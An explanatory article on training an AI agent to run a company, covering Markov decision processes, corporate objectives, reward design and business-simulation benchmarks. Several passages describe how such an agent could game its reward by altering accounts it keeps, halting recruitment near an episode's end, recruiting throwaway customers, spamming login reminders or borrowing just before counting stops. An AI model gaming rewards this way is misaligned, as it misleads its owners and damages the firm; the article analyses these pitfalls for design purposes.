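# Training an AI Agent to Run a Company: Objectives, Actions, Data and Simulated Markets

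## Running a company stated as a learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to make decisions by acting, receiving a numerical score for the results, and changing its behaviour to raise that score. It produced programs that beat the best human players at the board game Go, and since 2022 AI developers have used it on language models, at first to make their answers suit human preferences and later to improve their mathematics and programming. Some businesses have used it for narrow jobs with a quick, measurable result. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Back, 2021) describes how JPMorgan trained an agent to split large share orders into smaller ones that trade at better prices, and how Google trained one to run the cooling of its data centres and reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. Running a whole company is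 also a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next, but on a much larger scale.

### What a chief executive decides, and on whose terms

A chief executive sets or approves prices, hires senior staff, chooses which projects get money, raises funds and negotiates deals with other companies, but delegates a good part of this work. Graham, Harvey and Puri (2015), in *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms*, surveyed more than 1,000 chief executives of US-based companies about five financial decisions: how to finance the company, how much to pay out to investors, which companies to buy or merge with, how much to invest, and how to divide capital among divisions. The executives delegated mergers and acquisitions least. They delegated investment and the division of capital most, probably because people further down the company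 have the relevant knowledge. When they divided capital, they relied partly on projected cash flows and partly on a divisional manager's reputation and their own "gut feel". Graham and colleagues caution that surveys measure what people believe they do, but if executives do rely on gut feel, some of the job leaves no written record for an agent to learn from.

The chief executive works on terms that other people set. In Delaware, for example, the US state where many large American companies are incorporated, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do, under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. In most cases, a majority of the shareholders' votes can remove a director. Every director must be a natural person, so an AI agent cannot sit on the board, and any authority it has over the company comes from the people who do. The state's guide, Delaware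 Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. Courts leave such decisions alone, even unwise ones, so long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith. Directors may not make the company break the law for profit, but they otherwise have wide discretion over how to seek it. People have long disputed whether profit for shareholders should be the company's only aim.

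### A subscription firm as a Markov decision process

Imagine a small firm that sells appointment-booking software to hair salons. It has 2,000 subscribers who each pay $40 a month, twelve employees and $500,000 in the bank. Someone must set the price, the advertising budget and the number of support staff every month, and occasionally decide whether to borrow money or buy a rival.

The standard mathematical form for such a problem is the Markov decision process. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. Time runs in steps, which are months for the booking firm. At step *t*, the firm and its market are in some state *S*ₜ, and the agent takes an action *A*ₜ. One step later, the agent receives a reward *R*ₜ₊₁, a single number, and the firm and its market are in a new state *S*ₜ₊₁. A function *p*(*s*′,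 *r* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of each combination of next state *s*′ and reward *r*, given the current state *s* and action *a*.

The state is "Markov" if it contains everything about the past that affects the future. If salons still resent an outage from last spring and will leave sooner because of it, the state has to include that resentment. A list of this month's subscribers, price, staff and cash would not be enough.

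Everything that the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment. For the booking firm, that means the salons, the rivals, the bank and the board. Sutton and Barto also place the calculation of the reward in the environment, because the reward defines the agent's task. But if a company's agent is rewarded for the month's profit and also keeps the accounts, it can raise its reward by altering them.

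The agent's aim is to make the expected discounted return as large as possible:

E[*G*ₜ] = E[*R*ₜ₊₁ + γ*R*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*R*ₜ₊₃ + …]

The return *G*ₜ is the sum of all future rewards, and E is its average over all possible outcomes. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99 per month, a dollar that arrives a year later counts for about 89 cents. With γ = 0, only the next month counts. Unlike a game of chess, a company has no natural last step, so discounting is also needed to keep the sum finite.

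Suppose the booking firm is considering raising its price from $40 to $50. At $40, 2% of its salons cancel each month; at $50, 5% would. This example ignores costs and new customers, and each month's reward is that month's revenue.

| Price | First month | Total over 12 months | Total over 24 months | Endless, γ = 0.99 | Salons left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $80,000 | $861,000 | $1,537,000 | $2,685,000 | 1,569 |
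| $50 | $100,000 | $919,000 | $1,416,000 | $1,681,000 | 1,081 |

The higher price is ahead for seventeen months and behind after that, so the right decision depends on the horizon, the length of time over which the builder counts results. An agent that trains on one-year episodes will learn to raise the price, which is correct by the measure it received. The builder could lengthen the horizon or add a terminal value, a sum for whatever the firm still has when counting stops. Here, a terminal value would reward the agent for the 488 extra salons that the lower price keeps.

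### What the agent cannot see

The formula assumes that the agent knows the state, but no manager does. Two versions of the booking firm could have identical dashboards, each showing 2,000 subscribers and 2% cancellations, even though the salons are content in the first version and a third of them have begun trials of a rival's product in the second. The same price rise would do little harm in the first version and a great deal in the second. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent receives observations that depend on the state but do not reveal it, so it does better to act on the history of those observations than on the latest one alone.

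*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) builds this difficulty into a simulated subscription-software company that an agent runs for 500 days. The agent can query records of sales, cancellations and support, and read simulated social media. It cannot see how satisfied customers are, what they would pay, or when competitors will move. Each simulated customer has a hidden minimum quality for every price and subscribes only if the product exceeds it, so the agent has to infer those minimums from who joins and who leaves. Satisfaction affects the company's reputation, which affects how fast new customers arrive. A cut in support spending can therefore slow arrivals weeks later, and the agent could mistake the cause for weak advertising. The agent can also pay for market research, which is valuable for the information it provides. The booking firm could get such information by offering a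 $45 price to a hundred new salons.

### Policies, credit and whose decisions the agent learns from

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. A crude policy for the booking firm would be "raise the price by 5% if fewer than 1% of salons cancelled last month, and otherwise hold it." A language-model agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as databases and email. Its policy is the model itself, and training changes the probability of each thing it might write or do.

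Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions caused a later result. If 300 salons leave in September, the cause might be June's price rise, July's cut in support staff or a rival's launch in August. Language-model agents raise the same problem in training. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, cites a software-repair set-up in which an attempt averaged about 64 turns. When the only feedback is one score at the end, and the training method spreads it evenly, a mistake at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it. Zhang proves that an experimenter can get an unbiased estimate of the difference between two actions by restoring exactly the same state, trying each action from there and following the same rules afterwards. The booking firm would need a simulator to do this, because it cannot rerun June without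 the price rise.

On-policy learning uses the results of the agent's own current behaviour. For example, the agent sets the booking firm's price, watches the cancellations and adjusts. Off-policy learning uses decisions made by someone else or by an earlier version of the agent. If the agent studies nine years of the founder's pricing, the founder's habits are the behaviour policy. The learning is also offline if the agent can't gather any experience of its own. The founder's records contain no results for prices the founder never tried.

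### How language models learn from checkable results

The agents that researchers now put in charge of simulated companies are mostly language models that have already been trained with a good deal of reinforcement learning. The dominant method today is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose results a program can check instead of the human judgements that the earlier method relied on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives mathematical problem-solving and instruction following as examples of these tasks.

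*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the procedure in detail. The model writes sixteen answers to each question. A program compares each final answer with the known solution or, for a programming problem, runs the code against prepared tests. The training method then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the average of the sixteen rewards from that answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the sixteen rewards. If four answers are right and score 1 while twelve are wrong and score 0, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

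By October 2026 the tasks were longer and the batches larger. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the phone and electronics maker Xiaomi describes training steps of about 25,000 attempts, each more than 100,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models cost $2.6 million, and that model's score on a software engineering test rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The tasks included office work as well as code. For the office work, Xiaomi built local imitations of business software and graded the results against lists of yes-or-no criteria. A program checks some of these criteria, and another language model judges others.

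This training is only roughly on-policy. When a batch is full, Xiaomi's system interrupts the attempts still running and resumes them after the model has changed, so different parts of one long attempt can come from different versions of the model.

Both companies rely on being able to set the same task many times. Xiaomi restores each environment to a fixed starting point before every attempt. It discards any group in which all sixteen attempts passed or all failed, because training depends on differences in outcome within a group. The booking firm cannot rerun January, so it sees the result of only one price.

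### Four results in a career

If a strategy needs five years to show whether it worked, a chief executive with a twenty-year career sees four results. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. A company would need 24.5 million years to try that many five-year strategies one after another. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and no knowledge beyond the rules, and each game ended in a reward of +1 or −1. After three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in about forty days.

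The comparison makes running a company look slightly harder to learn than it is. A five-year strategy produces monthly sales and cancellation figures long before it ends, and many smaller decisions, such as the wording of an advertisement, show results within days. A language model has also already been trained on a vast amount of text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with no prior training. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero also started from a model trained on text, and it still went through millions of attempts. Pooling experience across firms would add relatively little data. A thousand chief executives with twenty-year careers supply 4,000 five-year results, less than a sixth of what Xiaomi's training uses in a single step. Each of those results also depends on economic luck and rivals' moves as well as the strategy, whereas the score of a Go game depends only on the moves played.

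A builder who wants an agent to run the booking firm therefore has four jobs. The first is to settle the objective, meaning what the owners want the firm to achieve, and find a reward that can stand in for it. The second is to list the actions the agent may take, from changing a price to signing a contract. The third is to collect records of what managers did in the past and interpret them cautiously, because they may omit the managers' reasons. The fourth is to give the agent somewhere to practise, since those records will be too few. It can practise in a simulated market, where the customers have to be invented, or in a real firm, which bears the losses from the agent's mistakes.

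## Choosing what the company should maximise

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes that someone prefers. The booking firm doesn't have one that the builder could copy into the agent, because the firm is a legal arrangement among people who want different things from it. Economists have found only narrow conditions under which all of a firm's owners would choose the same plan.

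### When every owner wants the same plan

Suppose Ann and Ben each own half of the booking firm. Ann is retired and wants cash now, while Ben is thirty and wants to be rich at fifty. The firm has $100,000 to spare, which it can either pay out or spend on better software that is certain to bring in $130,000 in two years. Anyone can borrow or save at 5% a year.

Ann does better if the firm invests, even if she wants to spend her money now. At 5% interest, $130,000 in two years is worth about $118,000 today, so she can borrow against her half, or sell it, and spend about $59,000 now instead of $50,000. Ben prefers the investment too, and so would any other owner, however patient or impatient. Economists call this Fisher separation. The firm picks the plan with the highest market value, and each owner uses the financial markets to turn their share into cash when they want it.

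The argument assumes that every future dollar has a market price, including dollars that arrive only in particular circumstances, such as "next March, if a rival has cut its price". Markets are called complete when they supply all these prices. The argument also assumes that the firm is too small to affect any price. Hart (1979) showed in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* that shareholders of such a small firm will want it to maximise the market value of its shares even when markets are incomplete. They may still disagree about how to do it. This matters a great deal for anyone building an agent, because most of a chief executive's decisions are about how to raise the firm's value.

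### Where the agreement breaks down

Now the firm has a choice between two plans that cost the same today. The steady plan brings in $100,000 next year whatever happens. The other is a bet on luxury salons, and brings in $160,000 if they thrive and $50,000 if they struggle. Nobody sells an asset whose payout depends on how luxury salons do, so Ann and Ben must each decide for themselves what such a payout is worth.

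Ann's income is safe. She would pay 48 cents today for a dollar that arrives next year only if luxury salons thrive, and the same for one that arrives only if they struggle. Ben works for a chain of luxury salons and would lose his job if they struggled, so he would pay 30 cents for the first dollar and 66 cents for the second. Both value a certain dollar next year at 96 cents, because the bank offers it to both of them at that price.

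| Plan | Income if luxury salons thrive | Income if they struggle | Worth today to Ann | Worth today to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $100,000 | $100,000 | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| Bet | $160,000 | $50,000 | $100,800 | $81,000 |

"Maximise profit" doesn't tell a firm which plan to choose when its future output has no market price. *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025), a survey of fifty years of work on this problem, defines profit as the market value of future output minus the cost of present input. Without a market price for the output, a manager cannot calculate profit. *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies* (Hart and Grossman, 1979) concluded that profit maximisation is not well defined in such an economy, and proposed maximising a weighted sum across shareholders instead.

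In 1974 the economist Jacques Drèze had proposed a rule of this kind, which weights each owner's private valuation by the shares they hold. If Ann and Ben own half each, the bet is worth $90,900 and the firm stays with the steady plan. Ann's half would gain $2,400 from the bet and Ben's would lose $7,500, so Ann could not pay Ben enough to accept it. If Ann owned 80%, the bet would be worth $96,840 and she could pay him enough. The firm's best plan can therefore change when shares change hands, even if its customers and costs stay the same. The rule also requires someone to know what each owner would pay for a dollar in circumstances that may never occur.

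Hart and Grossman's rule weights valuations by the original owners' shares and relies on those owners' beliefs about how the market would price each plan. Zierhut and Hara describe a counterexample in which every original owner would do better under a different plan, after suitable payments between them. They find that, in general, the more imperfect the market, the weaker the kind of agreement owners can reach.

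Some owners are also the company's customers or employees. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) points out that a General Motors shareholder who buys its cars may want low prices, and one who works there may want high wages. The booking firm would have this problem if it gave shares to its staff or to loyal salons. It already falls short of Fisher's conditions because its shares have no ready buyers and its owners pay more to borrow than they earn on savings.

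### The case for profit anyway

Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, defended profit on grounds that do not depend on complete markets. He argued that an executive is an employee of the owners and should run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends company money on a social cause is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding, without being elected, how to spend the proceeds. He made the same complaint about shareholders who push companies to support causes that other shareholders do not share.

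Friedman's basic principle is that managers should do what the owners want, which he assumed was usually to make a profit. He allowed that people might set up a company to run a hospital or a school instead, and its manager should then pursue that goal. He had no objection to a sole proprietor giving up profit for a good cause, because the proprietor is spending their own money.

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that a manager who must pursue several goals, with no rule for trading one against another, has no reasoned way to choose between plans. Nobody can hold that manager to account either, because almost any decision serves one of the goals. Jensen proposed making the company's long-run market value the single measure of success. His argument applies more strongly to an AI agent, because reinforcement learning requires a single number to maximise.

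### Owners who mind the harm

Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that managers should serve shareholders, but think he was wrong about what shareholders want. People pay extra for fair-trade coffee and electric cars, so they may also want the companies they own to give up some profit to avoid harm.

In their model, an owner choosing between plans scores each one as profit minus λ times the harm to outsiders. The weight λ runs from 0, for an owner who ignores outsiders, to 1, for an owner who counts a dollar of harm as heavily as a dollar of profit. Suppose plan A earns 100 and harms outsiders by 40, while plan B earns 80 and harms nobody. A scores 100 − 40λ and B scores 80, so an owner prefers B if λ is above 0.5. In general, the less harmful plan scores higher when λ exceeds the profit given up divided by the harm avoided, here 20/40. If the owners vote, the result depends on the median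 owner's λ.

Friedman would naturally answer that the company should choose A and let its owners spend the extra 20 on good works. That is better if 20 is enough to undo the harm. Hart and Zingales accept this reasoning for corporate charity, where owners can give the money away just as well themselves. But harm is often much cheaper to avoid than to undo. In their example, Walmart shareholders who worry about mass shootings may achieve less by donating their dividends to gun control than by having Walmart stop selling high-capacity gun magazines.

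An agent could not learn these preferences from share prices. In the model, people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in, so they will pay full price for shares in a company that has already chosen plan A. The shares are worth 100 under A and 80 under B, even if most owners would vote for B. A bidder could exploit the difference by offering 90 for a company following plan B and announcing that anyone who refuses will get 85 later. Each small owner knows that their own sale won't decide the outcome, so they all sell, and the bidder switches to plan A. Hart and Zingales note that American law and takeover defences now make such bids difficult.

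The main reply is Friedman's complaint about taxation. If owners of 60% of the shares vote for B, the other 40% lose 8 that they never agreed to give. Hart and Zingales also concede that ethical goals are hard to measure and could give managers an excuse to serve themselves. The model does not determine how many owners have weights above 0.5, which is an empirical question. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) provides some evidence that such owners exist. It reports a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may lower a company's market value.

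### Workers, customers and suppliers

Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004), in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”*, reject the idea that a company needs a single objective. They want managers to create value for all stakeholders, meaning anyone who can affect the company or is affected by it. They see profit as a result of doing this well. They argue that a single objective makes management harder, because nobody can trace how hiring a personnel director in Omaha will affect Friday's share price. They also think a single objective makes misconduct easier to excuse, and cite the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

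Much of this is compatible with pursuing profit. A firm that mistreats its customers will lose them, and *Corporate Social Responsibility Through Shareholder Governance* uses the term "enlightened shareholder value" for the view that treating stakeholders well can benefit shareholders in the long run. Freeman and colleagues say that managers must settle conflicts so that no group leaves the deal, which the booking firm would have to do anyway to make money. The two approaches differ most when a group can't leave. If moving five years of appointments to a rival's software would cost a salon more than a steep price rise, the firm may profit by imposing the rise.

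Sundaram and Inkpen (2004), in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”: A Reply*, object that their critics offer no empirically supportable theory to replace shareholder value. Those critics, Freeman and colleagues, do list successful companies that they say put purpose before profit, including Google and Johnson & Johnson, but a list of successes can't show how often the approach fails. Freeman and colleagues advise using judgement to resolve hard conflicts. An experienced manager may be able to do that, but someone building an AI agent still has to turn that judgement into a score or have people supply it case by case.

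### How little the law settles

Company law sets a goal for directors but gives no formula for it. In 2024 a Meta shareholder argued in a Delaware court that the company's directors owed duties to investors who, like most, also held shares in many other companies, so the directors should consider the harm Meta did to the rest of the economy. The court dismissed the case on 30 April. According to *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024), by Orrick, the law firm that defended Meta's board, directors must maximise the long-term value of the corporation they serve. The court thought this so basic that no earlier decision had needed to say it.

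Directors may still consider outsiders after the ruling, but they don't have to, as the title of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) indicates. Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta* notes that the pursuit of long-term value can involve "a broad spectrum of issues".

Executives sometimes describe the duty as stricter than it is. When Martin Shkreli's company Turing raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, he said Delaware law required him to maximise shareholders' financial return. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, since he could have decided against the increase because it would ruin the company's reputation, as it did. Courts would have deferred to either decision. The law gives a builder the objective of "long-term value" but doesn't specify a time horizon, a discount rate or how much a reputation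 is worth.

### Three owners and a vote that goes in circles

If neither economics nor law supplies the objective, the builder could ask the owners to vote. Suppose the founder, a family and a venture capital fund now own equal shares of the booking firm. They can grow the firm, run it for dividends or sell it.

| Owner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Growth | Dividends | Sale |
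| Family | Dividends | Sale | Growth |
| Fund | Sale | Growth | Dividends |

Each ranking is sensible. The founder never wants to sell, the family wants cash, and the fund wants to sell now or, failing that, to sell a bigger company later. But the founder and the fund prefer growth to dividends, the founder and the family prefer dividends to a sale, and the family and the fund prefer a sale to growth. No utility function can match these majorities, because it would have to give growth a higher number than dividends, dividends a higher number than a sale, and a sale a higher number than growth.

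Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. If the owners first vote between growth and dividends and then between the winner and a sale, they choose the sale. If they start with dividends against a sale, they end up with growth. An agent that obeyed every majority could prepare a sale, cancel it to pay dividends, cut the dividends to fund growth and then prepare a sale again. A majority would support every step, but the company would pay for lawyers and layoffs each time it repeated the cycle.

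Owners who differ only in how much weight they put on harm don't have this problem, because they line up on a single scale and the median owner's favourite plan beats every other in a majority vote. Asking the three owners how many dollars each plan is worth to them could also break the cycle, but all three would have reason to exaggerate. Hart and Zingales admit that market value may be the best practical objective when shareholders' social preferences differ enough. Profit would then be a compromise among owners who can't agree on anything better, which is a weaker claim than Friedman's but perhaps easier to defend.

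### Four ways to give an agent its goal

The simplest option is one number, such as the firm's estimated market value. Whoever chooses it must know in advance that the owners care about little else the firm affects, or that laws and contracts will protect whatever else they care about. They must also know how to value a firm whose shares nobody trades. A single number makes the agent's performance easy to judge afterwards, but the agent will exploit any gap between the number and what the owners meant by it.

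With a weighted sum, the agent maximises profit minus a weight times harm, plus perhaps another weight times customer satisfaction. Someone must know the weights, and the weights must remain right in situations that nobody has considered. If the owners set the weight on harm at 0.6, plan B beats plan A by 80 to 76. If the agent then discovers a plan C that earns 200 and does 150 of harm, C scores 110 and the agent chooses it. The owners may have meant only that they would give up a little profit to avoid a little harm. Past decisions give some evidence of the weights that managers used, but the owners' weights may differ.

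Weighted sums can also miss sensible compromises. Suppose minimal customer support scores 100 for profit and 0 for satisfaction, lavish support scores 0 and 100, and moderate support scores 45 on each. If the weights add up to 1, moderate support always scores 45 and at least one of the extremes scores 50 or more, so no choice of weights selects the moderate plan. The instruction "make as much profit as possible with satisfaction of at least 40" does select it.

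That instruction gives the agent one number to maximise under constraints. A limit of 10 on harm would rule out both A and C, but it would also rule out a plan that earned 1,000 and did 11 of harm. The people who set the limit must know how much harm to allow, and they should expect the agent to go right up to it, because harm below the limit doesn't reduce the number the agent is maximising. Uncertainty makes constraints harder to write. No firm can guarantee that it will never run out of cash, so the people writing that constraint have to set an acceptable risk, such as a 1% chance in any year. Someone must also decide which limit to relax if no plan satisfies them all.

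Even so, owners can probably settle constraints more easily than weights. Hart and Zingales suggest polling shareholders on questions such as whether they would accept lower returns to keep a shop from selling tobacco to children. Shareholders can answer that without deciding how much profit they would give up to prevent the sale of each packet.

The remaining option is a board that keeps revising the goal. It can begin with profit and a few limits, then correct the agent after seeing what it proposes, so it doesn't have to judge the value of plan C before anyone has thought of it. But the board must know in advance which decisions can't wait for its next meeting and which ones, such as a sale of the firm, the agent must never take alone. It must also understand the agent's proposals well enough to object, even though it often relies on figures the agent prepared. Finally, it needs a rule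 for how long a decision stands, or the founder, the family and the fund could switch the agent to a different plan every quarter, repeating the same cycle.

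## Turning the objective into a reward

Suppose the booking firm's owners have settled their differences and want the firm to be worth as much as possible in the long run. A bank statement doesn't show long-run value, so the builder has to reward the agent for something a program can calculate, such as cash, and pick a date to stop counting.

### The last six months

The booking firm launches a basic plan for one-chair salons at $10 a month. Each new subscriber costs $60 in advertising, and for the moment nobody cancels. The agent trains on two-year episodes, and its only reward is the firm's cash on the last day.

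With seven months to go, a new subscriber will pay $70 before the end, so the agent gains $10 by recruiting one. With six months to go it breaks even, and with five it loses $10. The agent therefore learns to stop recruiting for the last six months, a quarter of the episode.

The usual fix is to add a terminal value, such as a credit for each subscriber who remains on the last day. If the credit is $40, recruiting remains worthwhile until two months before the end, because two $10 payments plus the credit cover the $60 cost of recruiting a subscriber. If the credit is $70, the agent makes $10 on each subscriber it wins on the last day, so it spends all its remaining cash on advertising that day.

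That might be sensible. Once cancellations are counted again, a salon that will stay for twenty months is worth $200, so $60 is a good price for it on any date. But a salon that signed up to get a free hairdryer and will leave after one payment is worth only $10. The agent gets a $70 credit for either, and the hairdryer salons are easier to find. So $70 could be the right average for the firm's existing subscribers but far too high for the ones an agent recruits to collect the credit.

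The builder could instead forecast how long each salon will stay a customer. But if the forecast relies on how often salons log in, the agent can raise its reward by sending them pointless reminders to log in. The agent can also inflate a reward based on cash by borrowing $1 million the day before the end, unless the builder subtracts debts.

Scores based on final cash are still common. CEO-Bench, the 500-day software company benchmark, uses one. Very short horizons give odder results. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning model lost the least money and sold nothing.

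Another approach is to end the episode at a random time. If every month has a 1% chance of being the last, the agent can't tell when the final six months begin, so it can't exploit them. A payment due in *k* months then counts only if the episode is still running, which has probability 0.99ᵏ. In expectation, this is the same as discounting with γ = 0.99.

### What a dollar in five years is worth

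At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, $1 in five years is worth about $0.55 today. At 0.95, it is worth about $0.05. If the booking firm can spend $100,000 on rewriting its software and expects to gain $300,000 from it five years later, an agent using 0.99 values that gain at about $164,000 today and approves the project, while an agent using 0.95 values it at about $14,000 and rejects the project.

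A discount factor γ of 0.99 a month corresponds to an interest rate of about 13% a year, which a risky small firm might pay. A γ of 0.95 corresponds to 85% a year. The length of a step matters just as much. If a builder switches from monthly to daily decisions and keeps γ at 0.99, a dollar received a year from now is worth less than three cents today.

Builders still have a reason to choose a low γ. Luck accumulates over a five-year return, so the same price rise can look brilliant in one attempt and disastrous in the next, and the agent needs many more attempts to learn whether it was a good decision. A lower γ makes learning easier by removing much of the noise from later years, but it also gives the agent a preference for early profit that the owners didn't ask for. With γ below about 0.86, an agent wouldn't pay $60 to gain a subscriber who paid $10 a month forever.

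### Rewards along the way

A reward is sparse if most steps, or most attempts, earn nothing. Suppose the agent scores 1 if someone buys the booking firm for $100 million within seven years and 0 otherwise. Nearly every attempt in a simulator would score 0. A builder who discarded every group in which all attempts failed, as Xiaomi does, would have almost nothing left to train on.

The obvious remedy is to reward signs of progress such as investment, sales or profit, but each has a flaw. Investment arrives within months and shows that someone with money at stake has examined the firm. But owners give up shares in exchange, so an agent rewarded for every dollar raised would sell most of the firm for cash the firm doesn't need. Sales come in every day but don't reflect costs. Profit does, but only costs from the same period, so the agent can raise this quarter's profit by cutting customer support,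 even if the company loses salons next year as a result.

Human managers do the same thing. In 2005 John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal published a survey of 401 financial executives. About 80% said they would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project for the same reason, even if the delay cost the company some value, and 78% would give up value for smoother earnings. These are survey answers, not observed decisions, but executives have little reason to exaggerate this habit. They also know roughly what the cuts will cost, while an agent that trains on single quarters never learns about that cost because it comes after the reward.

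There is a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that it works if the extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ has the form

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where Φ is any number the builder attaches to a state. Let Φ be $70 for each subscriber, and take γ = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The agent gets $70 when a salon joins and loses $70 when it leaves. Compare that with a plain bonus of $70 for each sign-up. Under the plain bonus, an agent can sign a salon for one month, let it go and sign it again. Each round costs $60 and brings in $80, so the agent gains $20 while the firm loses $50. Under Ng's rule the $70 goes back when the salon leaves, and the agent loses the same $50 as the firm.

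Over a whole episode, these additions cancel except for the values of Φ at the start and the end. The agent can't change the starting value, and the proof requires the builder to set the final value to zero, because otherwise it acts as a terminal value. So the method speeds up learning but doesn't fix a flawed objective. An agent with final cash as its reward would learn sooner, but it would still learn to stop recruiting six months before the end.

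### Jobs that nobody can measure

Some of what the owners want has no usable measure. The booking firm can count new subscribers, but it can't easily measure how well its engineers have protected the software against a failure three years from now.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee with more than one task. In the version that fits here, the employee puts effort *t*₁ into sales and *t*₂ into reliability. The owner gains *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) and the employee bears a personal cost *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The owner sees sales, with some random noise of variance σ², and sees nothing of reliability. Pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus rate α times measured sales. If the employee would do some reliability work without a bonus, the best bonus rate for the owner is

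α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what one more unit of each kind of effort is worth to the owner, and *r* is how much the employee dislikes risk. The *C* terms with two subscripts measure how much each kind of effort makes further effort harder. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much effort the employee takes away from reliability for each extra unit put into sales.

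The denominator makes the best bonus smaller when the measure is noisier or the employee is more averse to risk. An AI agent need not dislike risk, so *r* can be set to zero, which makes the denominator 1 and leaves the best bonus equal to the numerator. If a unit of sales effort is worth 10, a unit of reliability effort is worth 8 and the ratio is 0.5, the best bonus is 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. If a unit of reliability effort is worth 20, the best bonus is zero, even though a unit of sales effort is still worth 10 and the firm measures sales perfectly.

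Holmström and Milgrom also considered an employee who cares how much they work but not which task they work on. Any bonus for sales, however small, then leads the employee to put no effort into reliability. If the firm is worthless without reliability, the owner should pay a flat salary.

A language-model agent doesn't get tired, but it has a limited budget and number of steps, so sales and reliability still compete for them. The flat salary is harder to copy. It works for people because many do a decent job without a bonus, out of habit or pride, but an agent that receives the same reward whatever it does learns nothing from it. The closest equivalent is to train only lightly on the measurable part of the job and rely on the good habits the model already has.

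Employment contracts have the same gaps, yet companies still function. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, made this comparison in their 2018 paper "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment". A contract is incomplete when it doesn't specify what each side should do in every circumstance. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything that might happen or prove in court everything that does. The paper discusses a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. Its reward doesn't mention the vase, so the robot has no reason to avoid it. A human worker hired to carry boxes would walk around the vase, knowing that an employer, a court or the neighbours would treat "don't break things" as part of the contract even if it isn't written down.

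They conclude that builders need to give AI systems some equivalent of this outside structure, so that a system can work out what people would read into its instructions. Language models have made this inference much easier, because their training text covers a great deal of contract law as well as everyday knowledge, such as that people don't want their vases broken. But an agent may still not act on that knowledge when its score depends on something else.

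### A vending machine with one number to maximise

The most detailed public evidence comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, which also has AI agents run real vending machines. In the simulation, an agent gets $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and a year to make money. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent can't pay this for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

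The company drew on its experience with real machines when designing the difficulties. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or offer one thing and deliver another, and even honest ones expect the agent to haggle. Deliveries run late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Under the instructions, only the agent's bank balance after one year counts, and unrealised profits don't. Stock, supplier relationships and customers' goodwill therefore have zero terminal value.

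In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

By mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the single-player test with $16,484, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. The best score has risen by roughly $820 a month, based on a straight line that Andon Labs fits to the leading models' results. The best agents work steadily all year and get low prices on stock by haggling or finding better suppliers.

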